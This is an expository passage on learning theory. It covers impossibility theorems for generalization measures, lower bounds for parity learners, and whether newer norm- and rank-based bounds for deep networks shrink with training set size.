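Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied formulas that estimate a trained predictor's true error from the predictor and its training set. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, they proved that no such formula can be accurate for every learning algorithm and every data distribution if the VC dimension of the class is at least twice the number of training examples.

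Take a set of points that the class shatters, at least twice as many as there are training examples, and choose the true labelling at random. Compare two learners:

- One always returns the same labelling, which happens to be the true one. Its true error is 0.
- The other returns a random labelling that agrees with the training examples. It gets about half of the unseen points wrong, so its true error is at least about 1/4.

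In both cases the formula receives a training set together with a random labelling that fits it. Because its input looks the same, its estimate must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Ordinary networks easily meet the condition. The construction of Zhang and colleagues needs only about 203,000 weights to produce every labelling of 100,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10, which is twice the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

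The theorem shows that a bound that uses only the training set, the predictor and the class must often be loose. The hard cases include labels unrelated to the images, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on real photographs. Gastpar and colleagues count the spectral, Frobenius and path-norm bounds as bounds of this kind, though they say that scholars may reasonably disagree about which bounds qualify.

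Even full knowledge of the learning algorithm may not be enough to estimate the true error reliably. A parity function is 1 if a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has a true error of either 0 or 1/2. Suppose the learner prefers a certain family of parity functions. A training set may fit both a function in the family and one outside it, and the learner returns the same function whichever is the true one. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, with fewer examples than input bits, any estimate of such a learner's true error is off by at least 1/4 in at least 14% of cases, even if the estimate uses a complete description of the learner. So if a learner does well on some of these problems, we cannot reliably tell when it has done so.

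They advise stating which data distributions or which algorithms a bound is meant for. The norm-based theorems state neither. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tight bound exists for an algorithm and a family of distributions if leaving out several training examples barely changes the algorithm's loss on those distributions. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear learner illustrates why this can work. Leaving out an example lowers the learner's score on it from 36 to about 4, which is still correct, so testing on left-out examples detects the tiny true error that uniform convergence misses.

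### What newer bounds change

According to one 2026 assessment, the 2019 results ended the attempt to explain deep learning with bounds over a class of networks, and nothing has replaced it. This is fair for the 2017 and 2018 bounds, which rise with n on MNIST, but too strong for all such bounds. The impossibility proofs concern constructed problems, and some newer bounds depend much more weakly on the norms.

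Suppose the product of the spectral norms grows in proportion to n while the margin stays fixed, as on MNIST. The older bounds then grow with n despite their factor of 1/√n. The bound in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* raises the product to the power p/(p+2), where p is the Schatten index. If the soft ranks do not grow with n, this bound would fall like n^(1/3 − 1/2) = n^(−1/6) at p = 1 and stay flat at p = 2. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, the product affects each direction only through a logarithm, so its growth would matter much less. That bound could still get worse if the features use more directions as the data set grows.

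Li and Xu present their pointwise bound as a way around uniform convergence. Giving each network its own complexity does not achieve this by itself, because Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 argument also covers such bounds when they are two-sided. Li and Xu state theirs as a one-sided bound, so the 2019 theorem alone does not show that it must be vacuous.

The experiments reported for these bounds do not show whether any of the three falls as fast as the test error when the training set size n grows. Li and Xu's experiments examine why overparameterization helps, how features change during training and which solutions SGD favors, but not the effect of n. The CIFAR-10 width sweep by Ledent and his co-authors held all spectral norms at 1, which removes the weight growth that caused the problem in 2019. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized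 Shallow Neural Networks* reports a bound that stayed below 1 as the width grew, but it never varied n within a task. Its networks were also trained only lightly, whereas the weight growth of 2019 appeared in networks that had to fit 99% of their examples with a wide margin. Repeating the 2019 sweep over n while measuring the path norm, the soft ranks and the feature dimensions would test all three bounds.
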